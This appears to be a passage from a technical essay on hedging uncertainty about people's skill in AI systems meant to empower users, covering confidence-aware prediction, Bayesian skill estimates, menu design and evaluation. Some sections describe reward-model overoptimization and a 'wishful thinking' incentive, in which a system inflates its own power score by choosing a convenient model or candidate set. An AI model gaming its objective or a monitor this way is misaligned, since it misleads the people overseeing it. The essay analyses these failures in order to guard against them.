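Oddly, the robot with the least trust in its model came closer to people than the adaptive one, possibly because a very wide forecast puts little probability on any one spot. The room was 3.66 metres square, and the robot had to stay out of a 30-centimetre square around the person. A forecast spread evenly over the room would put only 0.7% of the probability in that square, which is below the 1% limit. The robot added a margin for its own steering errors, so the true figure would be somewhat higher. Still, when a system acts on a fixed probability threshold, a less certain forecast does not automatically make it more careful.

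*Confidence-aware motion prediction for real-time collision avoidance* (Fridovich-Keil, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) analyses the method further and demonstrates it with a real quadcopter and a pedestrian. The version in Bajcsy's thesis needs only five values of β. Its forecast of a simulated car swerving around a pothole widens near the pothole and narrows again afterwards.

In a later driving test, *Online Update of Safety Assurances Using Confidence-Based Predictions* (2022) used a neural network to predict the movements of other cars. The network predicted that one car would stay behind the stop line at a junction, as the cars around it did, but it pulled out early. An approaching vehicle that tracked its confidence in the network detected the danger 47.8 metres before the line, about 2.3 seconds away at 21 metres per second. Without that tracking, it detected the danger at 5.83 metres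 and crashed despite braking as hard as it could. This is a single scene, but it shows how quickly a loss of confidence can change what a system does. Researchers are still working to speed up these calculations, as in *Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation* (2026).

### Why a low β misleads a power estimate

A robot usually gives people more room when it lowers β, its confidence in its model of them, but a system designed to empower people counts fewer options as available to them as it lowers β, and only one at β = 0.

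Suppose the most skilled of the three people, with w = 64, uses a menu of 15 options. The system can calculate human power without knowing what the person wants, but it can't measure their skill that way, because a press is only a mistake relative to some goal. If the system guesses the goal correctly every time, it records the person picking the right option 82% of the time. If it guesses wrong half the time, it records them picking the option it guessed only 42% of the time, the success rate of someone with w = 10. A system that fits a single β to this record will treat its own wrong guesses as the person's mistakes, so it will offer 9 options instead of 63, and the person will lose 1.19 bits.

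The error also distorts the incentive that Heitzig and Potham describe for leading people into situations with a higher β. If a higher β only means that the system predicts people better there, the system will lead them towards situations where they behave predictably and will count this as empowerment.

The repair is to use separate variables for skill and for how well the model fits:

P(action) = m × P(action given skill β and goal g) + (1 − m) × P₀(action)

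Here m is the probability that the system's account of the situation, including its guess about the goal, is correct. P₀ is a broad distribution for actions that the account doesn't explain. When predictions fail, m can fall while β stays the same. The system can then ask the person what they wanted, or return to its original range of candidates. For the three people, averaging in bits over that range gives a menu of 14 options, and the most skilled person loses 0.75 bits instead of 1.19.

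Fisac and colleagues describe part of what this requires. Their robot can hold a joint belief about β and other unknowns, such as the person's destination, and can re-estimate those unknowns when confidence falls. But their β still combines the person's errors with the model's. This does little harm when the system only needs a forecast, because both kinds of error make the person's next position less certain.

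A record from a single menu length cannot separate the two variables, as the example shows, but records from several lengths can:

| Explanation of the record | Apparent success with 3 options | With 15 options | With 63 options |
|---|---|---|---|
| w = 10, and the system always knows the goal | 83% | 42% | 14% |
| w = 64, and the system is wrong about the goal half the time | 49% | 42% | 26% |

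When the system guesses a person's goals wrong, the person appears to do badly even on a short menu, where someone with limited skill would do well. A designer who sees a person fail half the time with only 3 options should therefore suspect the system's guesses about goals before shortening the menu further.

### Planning for every likely action

Another method from robotics relies less on exact probabilities. Bansal, Bajcsy and colleagues (2019), in *A Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Based Framework for Predicting and Analyzing Human Motion*, use the model only to rule out unlikely actions. Any action with a probability of at least δ stays in the set, and the robot treats everything in the set as equally possible:

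likely actions = { a : P(a | current belief) ≥ δ }

The robot then works out every place the person could reach through a series of such actions and avoids all of them. Setting δ = 0 rules out no actions, so the robot plans for anything the person could physically do. As δ rises, the set of places to avoid shrinks, and Bansal and colleagues warn that too high a value makes the robot over-optimistic.

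The method's guarantee does not require accurate probabilities. If every action with a probability of at least δ for the real person also has a probability of at least δ under the robot's belief, the predicted region contains every place the person could reach through such actions. The model only needs to separate likely actions from unlikely ones, which is easier than estimating their probabilities accurately.

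In Bansal and colleagues' main example, the robot's model included two possible destinations, but the person walked to a third one midway between them. A standard Bayesian forecast put too little probability on the path straight ahead, and the simulated robot collided with the person. The likely-action set included that path even with δ = 0.2, and the robot passed safely. They demonstrated the same situations with a real wheeled robot and a person.

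The robot must also update its belief along each predicted path. If it used the initial belief at every step, its predictions would include a person who heads for one destination, then the other, then back again. Bajcsy explains that this would treat the person as choosing a new intention at random each time. The independent worst case in the touch and voice task had the same flaw, because it combined the weaknesses of two people. *A Robust Control Framework for Human Motion Prediction* (Bajcsy, Bansal and colleagues, 2021) presents a later version of the approach.

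Bansal and colleagues also calculated how long a robot takes to regain confidence. Their robot starts out 90% sure that a purposeful walker is wandering at random. If the person walks perfectly straight, the robot needs 3.2 seconds to become 90% sure that they are walking purposefully. If they keep veering by 15 degrees, about the most the model's threshold allows for a purposeful walker, it needs 11.2 seconds. An empowering system might similarly restrict someone with an unusual style for much longer than someone who behaves typically, even if both are equally capable.

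Likely-action sets transfer badly to menus. With δ = 0.05 and 3 options, the least skilled person has a 17% chance of making each wrong pick, so the wrong picks stay in the set. With 18 options, the chance of each wrong pick is only 4.8%, so the rule discards them all. The system would then predict that this person always succeeds, when they would succeed 19% of the time. In a walking task, an action just outside the set usually leads somewhere close to the predicted region, so leaving it out changes the prediction little. On a menu, 17 individually unlikely mistakes add up to an 81% chance of failure. A designer could avoid this by setting the threshold on total probability, for instance by keeping enough actions for their probabilities to add up to at least 95%.

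### Completing only what is predictable

The assistant in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* writes the predictable parts of a user's code. When a language model's prediction of what comes next is uncertain, the assistant stops and the user decides. A system that shortens a menu responds to uncertainty in the opposite way.

The developers build training examples from finished programs. They cut each program at a random point and keep the longest continuation that satisfies

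−log2 π̂(continuation | text so far) < η

where π̂ is the probability that the language model gives to the continuation and η is a threshold. The condition is the same as requiring a probability above 2^(−η). Every extra token (a word or a fragment of one) lowers the probability, so the procedure adds tokens one at a time until it reaches the limit. The assistant learns to write continuations of this kind and then stop.

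The developers justify the rule with effective empowerment. An action cannot carry more information about the future than the uncertainty in the action itself, so predictable typing has low effective empowerment. Unpredictable typing does not necessarily score high. An unpredictable line may be an important decision or just an arbitrary variable name, and the rule leaves the person to write both.

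The choice of η strongly affects where the method stops. In simulations, the developers used η = 0.32, which requires a probability of at least 80%. In their study with people, they used η = 4, which requires only about 6%, because pilot participants tended to prefer it. If every token has a probability of 90%, the method stops after 2 tokens with the first setting and after 26 with the second. The mathematics of empowerment does not determine which setting is right.

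In the simulations, a large language model played the programmer on 554 competition problems and could accept or reject each suggestion. The developers ran the experiment with two different simulated programmers, Gemma-3-27B and Llama-3.3-70B. These are the results for an assistant based on Llama-3.1-8B:

| Simulated programmer | Measure | Threshold method | Untrained assistant, up to 10 tokens |
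|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | Problems solved | 17.6% | 6.4% |
| Gemma-3-27B | Suggestions accepted | 67.0% | 64.9% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Problems solved | 28.2% | 15.6% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Suggestions accepted | 31.7% | 53.7% |

The threshold method solved the most problems with both simulated programmers and all three assistant models, although one of those leads was within the margin of error. For every assistant, the threshold method had the highest acceptance rate when Gemma was the programmer, but the short untrained suggestions had the highest when Llama was. A designer who measured success by acceptance could therefore reach opposite conclusions by changing the simulated programmer.

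This experiment does not test what happens when the human capability model is wrong. For each simulated programmer, the developers generated new training programs with that same model, so the assistant always learned from the programmer it would later help. Training the assistant on one programmer and testing it with the other would have shown more about the effect of a wrong model.

Eighteen people then worked on one of two Python problems, first alone for 25 minutes and then for 15 minutes with each of two assistants, in random order and without knowing which was which. They preferred the threshold method to an untrained assistant limited to 20 tokens 78% of the time. They accepted 8.1% of its suggestions, compared with 6.2% of the other assistant's, and later deleted fewer of the characters they had accepted. It also interrupted them less, making about 208 suggestions per person instead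 of 333. These results support the idea that people like an assistant that stops at the right point. The study did not report how many participants solved their problem with each assistant, so it does not show that people could achieve more with the threshold method.

A badly calibrated language model would shift the stopping point even if η stayed the same. Suppose the model gives each token a probability of 95% when the true probability is 90%. At η = 0.32, it allows 4 tokens instead of 2, and the whole continuation is correct 66% of the time instead of the required 80%. At η = 4, it allows 54 tokens, and the whole continuation is correct only 0.3% of the time. Overconfidence is more harmful at a higher η because the error compounds with every token. An underconfident model would stop early and leave the person to type routine code.

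Both mistakes do less harm here than on a menu, because the person can reject a suggestion or type the code themselves, whereas they cannot choose a menu option the system has removed. Overconfidence mainly takes up people's time with reading, and occasionally leads them to accept a wrong decision without noticing.

### Penalties under optimisation

A confidence penalty is more likely to fail when a system searches through many possible actions, because the search tends to find those whose value the models overestimate. The best-known evidence comes from reward models, which predict how much people would approve of a language model's output. A language model trained to score highly on a reward model often learns to produce outputs that the reward model overrates.

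In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), Coste and colleagues compared a single reward model with ensembles that used either their members' lowest score or the mean score minus a penalty for disagreement. Both rules nearly eliminated overoptimization when the system picked the best of many sampled answers, and reduced it when the researchers trained the language model by reinforcement learning. In *Helping or Herding?* (2023), Eisenstein and colleagues also found that ensembles helped, especially when their members were pretrained separately rather than differing only in the final stage of training. But some exploits survived because every member made the same mistake.

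A power estimate would have the same weakness. Suppose a system uses three models to compare 100 interface designs that all give the person equal power, and the models' errors have a standard deviation of 1 bit and a correlation of 0.8. The highest average estimate will be about 2.3 bits too high. Subtracting a penalty of one standard deviation of the models' disagreement still leaves an overestimate of about 2 bits, because the models share some of their error. If their errors were independent, the overestimate would be about 1.4 bits before the penalty and 1 bit after it. Here, a designer would gain more from using models with different sources of error than from applying the penalty.

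## Updating estimates of skill and error from interaction

A designer can choose candidate models with different sources of error, but needs evidence about the person to tell which one fits them. This evidence is easiest to use when the person later confirms which option they wanted, because the system can then count each choice as a success or a miss.

### What ten choices reveal

Bayes' rule multiplies each candidate's weight by the probability of the observed record under that candidate. After s successes in n choices from a menu of k options,

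new weight of w ∝ old weight of w × p^s × (1 − p)^(n − s), where p = w / (w + k − 1)

The system then rescales the weights so that they add up to 1. With 15 options, a person with a skill weight of 4, 16 or 64 picks correctly 22%, 53% or 82% of the time, respectively. If someone picks correctly 8 times in 10, equal starting weights on the three candidates become about 0.0004, 0.18 and 0.82, so ten choices almost rule out the least skilled candidate.

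After the update, averaging in bits gives a menu of 50 options instead of 14. Planning for the worst case still gives 3, because Bayes' rule leaves some weight on every candidate that could have produced the record.

One remedy is to take the worst case only over a 95% credible set, the smallest group of candidates whose weights add up to at least 95%. Here the set contains the two more skilled candidates, so the worst case is the one with w = 16, and the menu grows from 3 options to 15. Minimizing the largest regret over the same set gives a menu of 31 options.

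A credible set depends on the starting weights as well as the evidence. A designer who gives the least skilled candidate a starting weight of 4% has excluded that candidate from the set before the person makes any choices. Bayes' rule also compares only the candidates on the list. If none of them resembles the real person, the weight still concentrates on whichever candidate fits least badly, and the system becomes confident in a wrong model.

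### How caution can preserve itself

How much a choice reveals about a person's skill depends on the menu. With 3 options, the three people pick correctly 67%, 89% and 97% of the time, so even a beginner often looks competent. Suppose a system starts with the worst-case menu of 3 options and reviews the menu after ten choices, using a 95% credible set. The table compares the possible records from those choices with the record from 15 options.

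| Record | Weight on w = 4 | Weight on w = 16 | Weight on w = 64 | Next menu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 of 10 correct with 15 options | 0.04% | 18% | 82% | 15 options |
| 9 of 10 correct with 3 options | 12% | 55% | 33% | 3 options |
| 10 of 10 correct with 3 options | 1.6% | 29% | 69% | 15 options |

A single miss in ten tries keeps the person on the short menu. The most skilled candidate has a 74% chance of succeeding on all ten, but the middle candidate, whose best menu has 15 options, has only a 31% chance. A second run with nine successes in ten would cut the weight on the least skilled candidate to 3.6% and allow the longer menu, so in this example the caution delays the longer menu but doesn't rule it out.

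The delay grows when the candidates are harder to tell apart. Statisticians measure the evidence for one candidate over another by the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities of the observed choices under each. If the person's true w is 64, a choice from 3 options provides 0.045 nats of evidence on average against w = 16, and a choice from 15 options provides 0.18. Odds of 20 to 1 require about 3 nats, which takes roughly 67 choices from 3 options or 17 choices from 15 options.

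A menu with only one option provides no evidence about a person's skill, because everyone picks that option correctly. Strict worst-case rules and large penalties for disagreement can both lead a system to offer such a menu, and a system that starts with one can observe someone for years without learning anything about their skill.

The menu formula also shows which menu is most informative. The information that one choice gives about β is p(1 − p), which is greatest when the person succeeds half the time. That happens with w + 1 options. When ζ = 2, the person's best menu has just two fewer options, so a system that offers it based on a roughly correct estimate gets nearly as much evidence as any menu could provide. A designer who sets ζ to 10, so that people succeed about 90% of the time, gets about a third as much from each choice.

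The system also tends to detect option clutter sooner than over-restriction. If it gives the least skilled person 63 options because it believes they are the most skilled, each choice provides 0.48 nats of evidence against that belief, so reaching odds of 20 to 1 against it takes about 6 choices. If it gives the most skilled person 3 options because it believes they are the least skilled, each choice provides 0.29 nats, and reaching the same odds takes about 10.

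### Offers as experiments

A cautious system can avoid this problem by occasionally offering a longer menu as a trial. Suppose it offers 15 options for four choices, then returns to 3 unless the results support the longer menu. If the person is the most skilled of the three, those four choices give average odds of about 25 to 1 against their being the least skilled. If they are the least skilled, their chance of success on each of the four choices drops from 67% to 22%, so they make about two more wrong picks in total. Staying with the short menu also has a drawback, because the most skilled person loses 1.84 bits each time the system offers 3 options instead of 15.

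Two extra mistakes do little harm only if the person can undo them, so a trial menu should leave out anything irreversible. It should also keep the familiar options in their usual places so that the person can ignore the rest. The menu also needs enough options to be informative. Adding only a fourth option raises the evidence for w = 64 over w = 16 from 0.045 nats per choice to 0.064, so a system that adds one option at a time will learn slowly.

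The 95% limit can also make the menu unstable. Suppose someone succeeds ten times out of ten, which moves them from 3 options to 15, and then misses the next two. The weight on the least skilled candidate rises to 10%, and the system returns to 3 options. Someone of middle skill would miss twice in a row 22% of the time, and a menu that keeps changing length is hard to learn. A designer could require stronger evidence for shortening a menu than for keeping it, though this would leave a real beginner with the longer menu for more time.

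Asking a question often loses the person fewer bits than a trial does. With γ = 0.99 and ζ = 2, a question that delays the person by one step loses them about 0.03 bits, while a trial with 15 options loses the least skilled person 0.85 bits on each choice. The answer doesn't have to be very reliable. If 80% of people with w = 64 and 40% of people with w = 16 would say yes to a longer menu, a yes doubles the odds in favour of w = 64, which is as much evidence as about 15 choices from the 3-option menu. But the system needs to know how often each kind of person says yes, and nobody has measured this for human power.

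Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2026), in *Propose to Learn, Learn to Propose*, give the fullest account of offers as experiments. Their assistant suggests changes to a piece of work, such as a block of code, and the user accepts or rejects each one. The user might reject a good suggestion because it is too large to check, so they model the response as

P(accept) = logistic( κ × [value gain − ρ × g(distance)] )

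The logistic function turns any number into a probability. Distance measures how much the suggestion differs from the current work, and g converts it into difficulty. The parameter ρ sets how strongly difficulty discourages this user, and κ sets how decisively they respond.

A suggested change gives almost no information about ρ if it is so small that anyone can check it or so large that everyone rejects it. Zhu and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, the user is more likely to reject than accept the suggestion that is most informative about ρ. In their numerical example, the user would accept it only about 17% of the time. An assistant that tries to maximise its acceptance rate will therefore avoid the suggestions that would teach it most about what the user can evaluate.

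Further tests used a planner that predicts how each possible response would change its beliefs before it makes a suggestion. In one task, it had two suggestions in which to reach the user's preferred goal. It used the first to identify that goal and succeeded 81.5% of the time, compared with 55% for a planner that considered only the immediate result. A planner that looked two steps ahead but ignored how responses would change its beliefs succeeded 55.5% of the time, so nearly all the benefit came from learning. However, the average value of the outcome rose only from 4.53 to 4.73, because even the wrong goal was worth 4 out of a possible 5.

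In a longer task, the same planner succeeded 51.5% of the time when suggestions were hard to evaluate, compared with 21.5% for the best method that did not plan ahead. When suggestions were easier to evaluate, it had no advantage. Zhu and colleagues tested only simulated users who followed the response model that the planner assumed, so the results show that probing can help when that model is right, but not whether it helps when the model is wrong.

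### When the person's goal is unknown

All these calculations assume that the system eventually learns what the person wanted. Without that, the record may contain no evidence about skill. Suppose someone wants each of k options equally often, and the system doesn't know which one they want this time. The probability that they press any particular button is

(1/k) × w / (w + k − 1) + ((k − 1)/k) × 1 / (w + k − 1) = 1/k

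The skill weight cancels out. The record is equally probable under every candidate, so no number of presses changes the weights.

Systems can look for indirect signs of success, such as whether the person undoes a choice, but these signs are ambiguous. Suppose the least skilled person chooses among 15 options and undoes only half of their wrong picks, settling for the rest. They succeed 22% of the time but appear to succeed 61% of the time, as someone with w = 22 would. The system would then offer them 21 options when 3 would be best, and they would lose 1.19 bits.

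People also undo correct choices because they change their minds. If the most skilled person undoes a fifth of their correct choices, their apparent success rate with 15 options drops from 82% to 66%, and the system will estimate their skill weight at about 27. Estimates based on undos can therefore be too low for experts as well as too high for beginners.

This is awkward for Heitzig and Potham, who deliberately designed their proposed system not to form beliefs about what a person wants. They mention a compromise in which the system starts ignorant of people's goals and learns about them gradually. Designers would set how fast it learns and unlearns, which would place it somewhere between a purely empowering system and an ordinary assistant. A narrower compromise would be for the system to ask what the person wanted from a particular choice, use the answer only to score that choice, and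 then discard it. The system could then estimate skill without building a model of the person's goals.

### Estimating skill without seeing the target

Researchers who study games have found ways to estimate skill without knowing what a player was aiming at. *Estimating Agent Skill in Continuous Action Domains* (Archibald and Nieves-Rivera, 2024) uses darts as its main example. The observer sees the scoring regions on the board and where each dart lands. If the observer also knew the target, the standard deviation of the misses would directly give the player's precision. Without the target, a dart in a low-scoring region could be an inaccurate throw at a well-chosen target or an accurate throw at a poorly chosen one.

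Their method considers every possible target:

P(x | σ, β) = Σ P(t | σ, β) × P(x | t, σ), summed over all targets t

Here x is where the dart lands and σ is the player's execution noise, the typical size of their physical error. The player chooses targets by the Boltzmann formula, with each target's expected score as its value. The method keeps a weight on each of 1,089 combinations of σ and β and updates all the weights after every throw.

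In simulations with players who chose targets by this formula, the typical error in σ after 1,000 throws was about 6 millimetres, on a range from 3 to 150. A version that kept separate weights for σ and β, instead of a weight for each combination, had a typical error of 26 millimetres. Both kinds of skill affect the same evidence, so a system that estimates one while averaging over the other loses information about how they are related.

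The quality of the players' decisions was much harder to estimate. Archibald and Nieves-Rivera measured it on a scale where 0 means choosing targets at random and 1 means always choosing the best one. For the same players, the typical error after 1,000 throws was between 0.30 and 0.35, depending on how they converted the weights into a single estimate. If the true values had been spread evenly over the scale, always guessing 0.5 would have done slightly better, with a typical error of 0.29. The estimates were good for players with very little execution noise and poor for those with a lot, because the noise masked their decisions. In a longer game where players count down from 201 points, the typical error fell to about 0.09.

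Menu length is hard to set well because the best length depends on the person's decision quality, which is harder to estimate than execution noise. Execution noise mostly affects how many confirmations to ask for, where a wrong estimate does less harm.

The method also depends on knowing what counts as success. Some simulated players deliberately aimed far from the best target to disguise their skill, and the typical error in estimating σ for them rose to about 15 millimetres. Someone who wants something that isn't in the system's list of goals could have a similar effect. Archibald and Nieves-Rivera also assume that players know their own precision, but doubt that people always do. The same doubt applies to a system that asks people how skilled they are.

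They then applied the method to 20 professional baseball pitchers, the ten who allowed the fewest walks per inning in the league and the ten who allowed the most, using between 80 and 1,000 pitches of each type. The estimated execution noise separated the two groups perfectly. This is encouraging, but the groups came from opposite extremes and nobody knows the pitchers' true precision.

Someone may also fail because they can't plan far enough ahead. Jacob, Gupta and Andreas (2023), in *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*, represent this with a planning budget b, such as the number of moves that a person considers:

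P(action) = Σ P(b) × P(action | goals, b), summed over all budgets b

Planning separately for every budget would be slow, but many planning methods improve their answer step by step, so one long run also produces the answers for all the shorter budgets. The method fits the goals and the distribution of budgets together.

Jacob and colleagues first tested their method on simulated people who looked 1, 2, 5, 10 or 20 steps ahead in a maze. It recovered the five planning budgets almost perfectly and predicted 44% of moves, compared with 20% for a Boltzmann model. The Boltzmann model's fitted β did not differ significantly between the five budgets, so a power estimate based on that model would treat all five alike.

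The method's advantage in prediction nearly disappeared with real people. In chess, it predicted 44.2% of moves, against 43.8% for a rival method that adjusted a different part of the search. In a game where people describe colours to each other, it was right 84.0% of the time, against 83.9% for the rival Boltzmann method. The inferred budgets rose, as expected, with chess players' ratings and the time they had to think. However, Jacob and colleagues fitted the budgets to groups of players, using about 75,000 chess moves, so they did not show that the method can identify one person's budget from a short record.

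Estimates for individuals need far fewer observations when the model of the limitation is correct. In *More Than Irrational*, a simulated user sees an object in one room, then must remember it to choose the right turn in a maze. At every step, each memory of the object has a fixed chance of disappearing. Using only the user's movements, the assistant cut its error in estimating this chance by 90% within 45 steps and by 95% within 78. Partway through one run, it still considered both 0.4 and 0.6 plausible, because users with different memories can behave alike. It learned to leave users with good memories alone, remind forgetful users of what they had seen, and give directions to users who forgot the object almost immediately.

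The assistant was given the maze, the correct turning and the rule for how memories fade, and had to estimate only one number. A real system would have much less information, so 45 steps is probably close to the best it could achieve.

Extra measurements can help separate the possible causes of a mistake. *Reading Cognition as Decisions Unfold in Words* (2026) describes a model that fits one set of parameters to a person's choices and another to signals about how the person carried out those choices. Two people who take the same route through a task can then have different profiles. An empowering system could use a similar split to recognise someone who always finds the right option on a long menu but needs great effort to do so.

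### People whose skill changes

Most of these methods assume that skill stays the same. Suppose a person at the highest skill level makes 100 choices, each from 15 options, and then drops to the lowest level, perhaps because of an injury. If the system weights old and new evidence equally, it needs about 95 more choices before it assigns equal probability to the two levels. The longer someone has done well, the longer the system takes to detect that they need help.

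The usual remedy is to let old evidence fade:

new weight ∝ (old weight)^f × probability of the latest choice

The forgetting rate depends on f, which lies between 0 and 1. At f = 1 the system forgets nothing, and at lower values its memory is roughly 1 / (1 − f) choices long. With f = 0.94, that is about 17 choices, and the system detects the injury after only about 11. Without new evidence, this formula moves the weights back towards equality, so a designer who prefers other starting weights has to build them into the formula.

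Forgetting can also make excessive caution permanent. Suppose the middle person, whose best menu has 15 options, starts with 3, and the system uses f = 0.94 and a 95% credible set. A typical record leaves about 7.5% of the weight on the least skilled candidate, however long the person continues, because old evidence fades as fast as new evidence arrives. The menu will usually stay at 3. If the same person starts with 15 options, a typical record leaves only 2.1% on that candidate, and the menu will usually stay at 15. Two equally skilled people could therefore keep very different menus indefinitely, just because they started with them. Without forgetting, a typical record would lead the system to lengthen the short menu after about 21 choices.

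A designer could use slower forgetting with short menus, or repeat the trials with longer menus so that strong evidence keeps arriving. It would also make sense to forget more after a long absence than a short one, since many changes in skill depend on elapsed time rather than the number of choices.

Nieves-Rivera and Archibald (2024), in *Approximate Estimation of High-dimension Execution Skill for Dynamic Agents in Continuous Domains*, tested a form of forgetting in simulated darts. Their method keeps 1,000 guesses about the player's skill and gives more weight to those that fit each throw better. When it replaces the set, it copies 90% of the new guesses from the old ones, favouring those with more weight, and draws the other 10% at random. It also shifts every guess slightly. The random guesses let the method detect a change in skill to a level that none of the old guesses cover.

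Over 100 throws, some players changed abruptly from accurate to inaccurate or the reverse. The earlier method, which assumes constant skill, never fully recovered, while the new one recovered quickly. The new method had more trouble with gradual change. It was still more accurate than the old one, but its error was growing as the 100 throws ended. An empowering system might similarly cope better with a sudden injury than with slow improvement or decline.

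Nieves-Rivera and Archibald also ran both methods on six baseball pitchers, and the estimates often differed widely. For Tucker Davidson, the older method implied that a fastball aimed at the middle of the strike zone would land inside the zone 47% of the time, and the newer one 95%. They could not tell which was more accurate. With ζ = 2, if every goal's chance of success differed by this much, a power estimate would change by about 2 bits. More data of the same kind might not show which method is more accurate, because the two make different assumptions about how pitchers miss.

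Skill can also change because of the help people receive. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) followed people solving logic puzzles with an AI system available, and fitted a Bayesian model of how much each person improved. Almost everyone seemed to get better, but the credible intervals for individuals were wide. How much people reasoned on their own predicted their short-term gains better than how often they asked the AI for help. This is an association and does not establish that working alone caused the improvement. If practice does help in this way, someone who never sees more than 3 options may stay less skilled than they could have been, and the system will then keep the menu short because of that lower skill.

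## Testing the estimate and limiting its caution

After choosing a hedging rule, a designer still has to test whether it helps the people who use the system. Success rates alone are not enough, because they are highest when the system offers too few options. A useful test must detect option clutter and over-restriction separately, and distinguish both from a general bias towards caution.

### A test that can detect both errors

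The tester can assign each person random goals from the menu and record how often they attain them, then repeat the measurement with half as many options and with twice as many. The original menu was cluttered if human power rises with fewer options, and too restrictive if it rises with more.

Suppose the system averages power in bits over candidates with skill weights of 4, 16 and 64, and therefore offers 14 options. The tester recruits four people whose skill matches none of the candidates, two of them outside the range altogether. With ζ = 2, the menu formula predicts these results:

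| Skill weight w | Success with 14 options | Change in power with 7 options | Change in power with 28 options |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 13% | +0.81 bits | −0.90 bits |
| 8 | 38% | +0.17 bits | −0.47 bits |
| 32 | 71% | −0.51 bits | +0.22 bits |
| 128 | 91% | −0.85 bits | +0.73 bits |
| Average | 53% | −0.10 bits | −0.11 bits |

The system has not told the four people apart, so it gives each of them 14 options. The two less skilled people would do better with fewer, and the two more skilled people would do better with more. On average, 14 still seems about right, since halving or doubling the menu makes results slightly worse.

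Suppose instead that a system estimates skill accurately but has a fixed bias, always offering a quarter of the best number of options. Doubling the menu then gives people 0.47 bits, whatever their skill. More data about each person would reduce the errors in the table but not this bias. To tell the two apart, the tester should repeat the measurements after the system has watched people for a while.

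The tester should sort people into skill groups using a separate task. If the system's own estimates define the groups, an expert it misclassifies as a beginner will be grouped with the beginners, and that group's average may hide the error. Simulated users can stand in for people in early tests, but they should come from a different source than the candidate models.

Two comparison systems make the results easier to interpret. One is given each person's true skill, which shows how much power anyone could gain from a better estimate. The other uses a single estimate instead of an ensemble. In this example, a single estimate of w = 16 gives 15 options, so using the ensemble changes the menu by one option before any data arrive.

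Single estimates that the designer has lowered by a fixed factor are also worth including, because the worst-case rule amounts to one of these here. An ensemble is worth using only if it leaves people with less regret than the best of these lowered estimates.

Such a test needs a lot of data, especially from beginners, because human power depends on the logarithm of the success rate, which is hard to measure when successes are rare. For the person with w = 128, the gain from 28 options reaches twice its standard error after roughly 20 attempts with each menu, while for the person with w = 2, the gain from 7 options takes roughly 480 attempts with each menu to reach that level. Testers will usually have to pool data from several people of similar skill.

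Some existing tests mostly detect one kind of error. Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025), in *HumanAgencyBench*, used language models to write 3,000 queries from simulated users and to score the replies of 25 AI models on six behaviours that support human agency. One behaviour is asking clarifying questions, but every query used to test it lacks crucial information, so the test can't show whether a model also asks when it doesn't need to. Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that experienced users may prefer an immediate answer based on reasonable assumptions.

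Another part of the benchmark tests for one kind of overreach. The simulated user states an unusual value, such as a preference for palindromes, and the model loses points if it steers the user towards something more conventional, such as money. Anthropic's models scored best overall but worst on this part. Sturgeon and colleagues discourage people from treating the benchmark as a leaderboard, and this result shows why a single total can mislead.

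### Monitoring a system in use

Once a system is in use, nobody will keep halving and doubling its menus. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues propose a measure that designers can calculate from ordinary logs, which they call the satisfaction floor. It requires a list of N possible goals, and it divides the log into windows in which the person pursues one goal each. The log then supplies two averages:

- efficacy, P: the share of windows in which the person attained the goal they were pursuing;
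- specificity, K: the average number of goals on the list that came true in a window, whether or not the person wanted them.

Dividing K by N gives q, the chance that an outcome satisfies a goal picked at random. If each goal is equally likely, then

R ≥ P × log2(P / q) + (1 − P) × log2((1 − P) / (1 − q))

R is goal revelation, the number of bits an observer learns from outcomes about which goal the person was pursuing. The right-hand side is the floor. It is zero when P equals q, that is, when people attain their own goals exactly as often as they would by chance, and it rises as P moves away from q in either direction.

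On the four-lamp panel, someone with w = 7 lights the right lamp 70% of the time. Each press lights exactly one lamp, so K = 1 and q = 0.25. The floor is 0.7 × log2 2.8 + 0.3 × log2 0.4, or about 0.64 bits, out of a maximum of 2.

This calculation doesn't involve β or any other part of the capability model, so it can expose errors in that model. A model in which this person never made mistakes would predict an efficacy of 100% and a floor of 2 bits, which would not match the log. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also derive a floor from human power itself, but that floor can't be calculated from a log, because it depends on how people would act if they pursued goals they may not have.

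The satisfaction floor is only a lower bound on how much the outcomes reveal about a person's goal, and outcomes can reveal a goal that the person never attains. If someone swaps the labels so that every press lights a wrong lamp, the success rate P is 0 and the floor is log2(4/3), or 0.42 bits. For a person who succeeds 61% of the time, the floor is also 0.42 bits. Designers therefore also have to check that P is above q.

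The floor also doesn't reflect the loss of a goal that isn't on the list. Suppose the most skilled of the three people in the menu example, with w = 64, gets only 3 options. If the list contains just those 3 goals, efficacy is 97% and the floor is 1.36 bits, close to the maximum of 1.58. If the list includes 60 other goals, all 63 are equally likely, and the person gives up whenever their goal is missing from the menu, efficacy falls to 4.6% and the floor to 0.21 bits. A log of only what the system offered won't show most over-restriction, so designers need to ask people what they came to do.

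Ruiz-Serra and colleagues intend the floor as a monitor and warn against using it as a training signal, because rewarding a system for its own measurement corrupts the measurement. The menu example shows one way this could happen. If the list always matches the menu, the floor for the most skilled person falls from 2.54 bits with 15 options to 2.05 bits with 63, although their human power is higher with 63, so a system trained to raise the floor would take options away from them.

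### Wishful thinking

A system that maximises human power calculates its score with its own model of the person, so a convenient model raises its score. Heitzig and Potham warn about this "wishful thinking", which they say could come from faults in training the world model, setting its level of detail or choosing the list of goals.

The menu example shows how much an inaccurate model of a person's skill could inflate the system's score. With an accurate model of the least skilled person, the system offers 3 options and scores 0.42 bits. If the model changes to w = 64, the system offers 63 options and scores 4.02 bits. This change raises the score by 3.6 bits but lowers the person's real power by 2.53.

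Hedging doesn't remove this incentive, because the system can also score higher with a convenient choice of candidates. Under the worst-case rule, dropping the candidate with w = 4 raises the score from 0.42 bits to 2.09 bits. Under a rule that penalises disagreement, replacing the candidates with near-copies of one another removes the penalty. Whoever maintains the ensemble should therefore have to use data about people to justify deleting a candidate.

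The list of goals can have the same problem. If it contains eight slight variations on something that will happen anyway, the formula assigns a person log2 8 = 3 bits of power even if they control nothing. Heitzig and Potham suggest deriving the goals mechanically from the states of the world model, for instance by making every state a goal. This makes it harder to pick a list that gives a convenient result, but the result still depends on how finely the model divides the world into states.

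### Keeping the estimator separate from the policy

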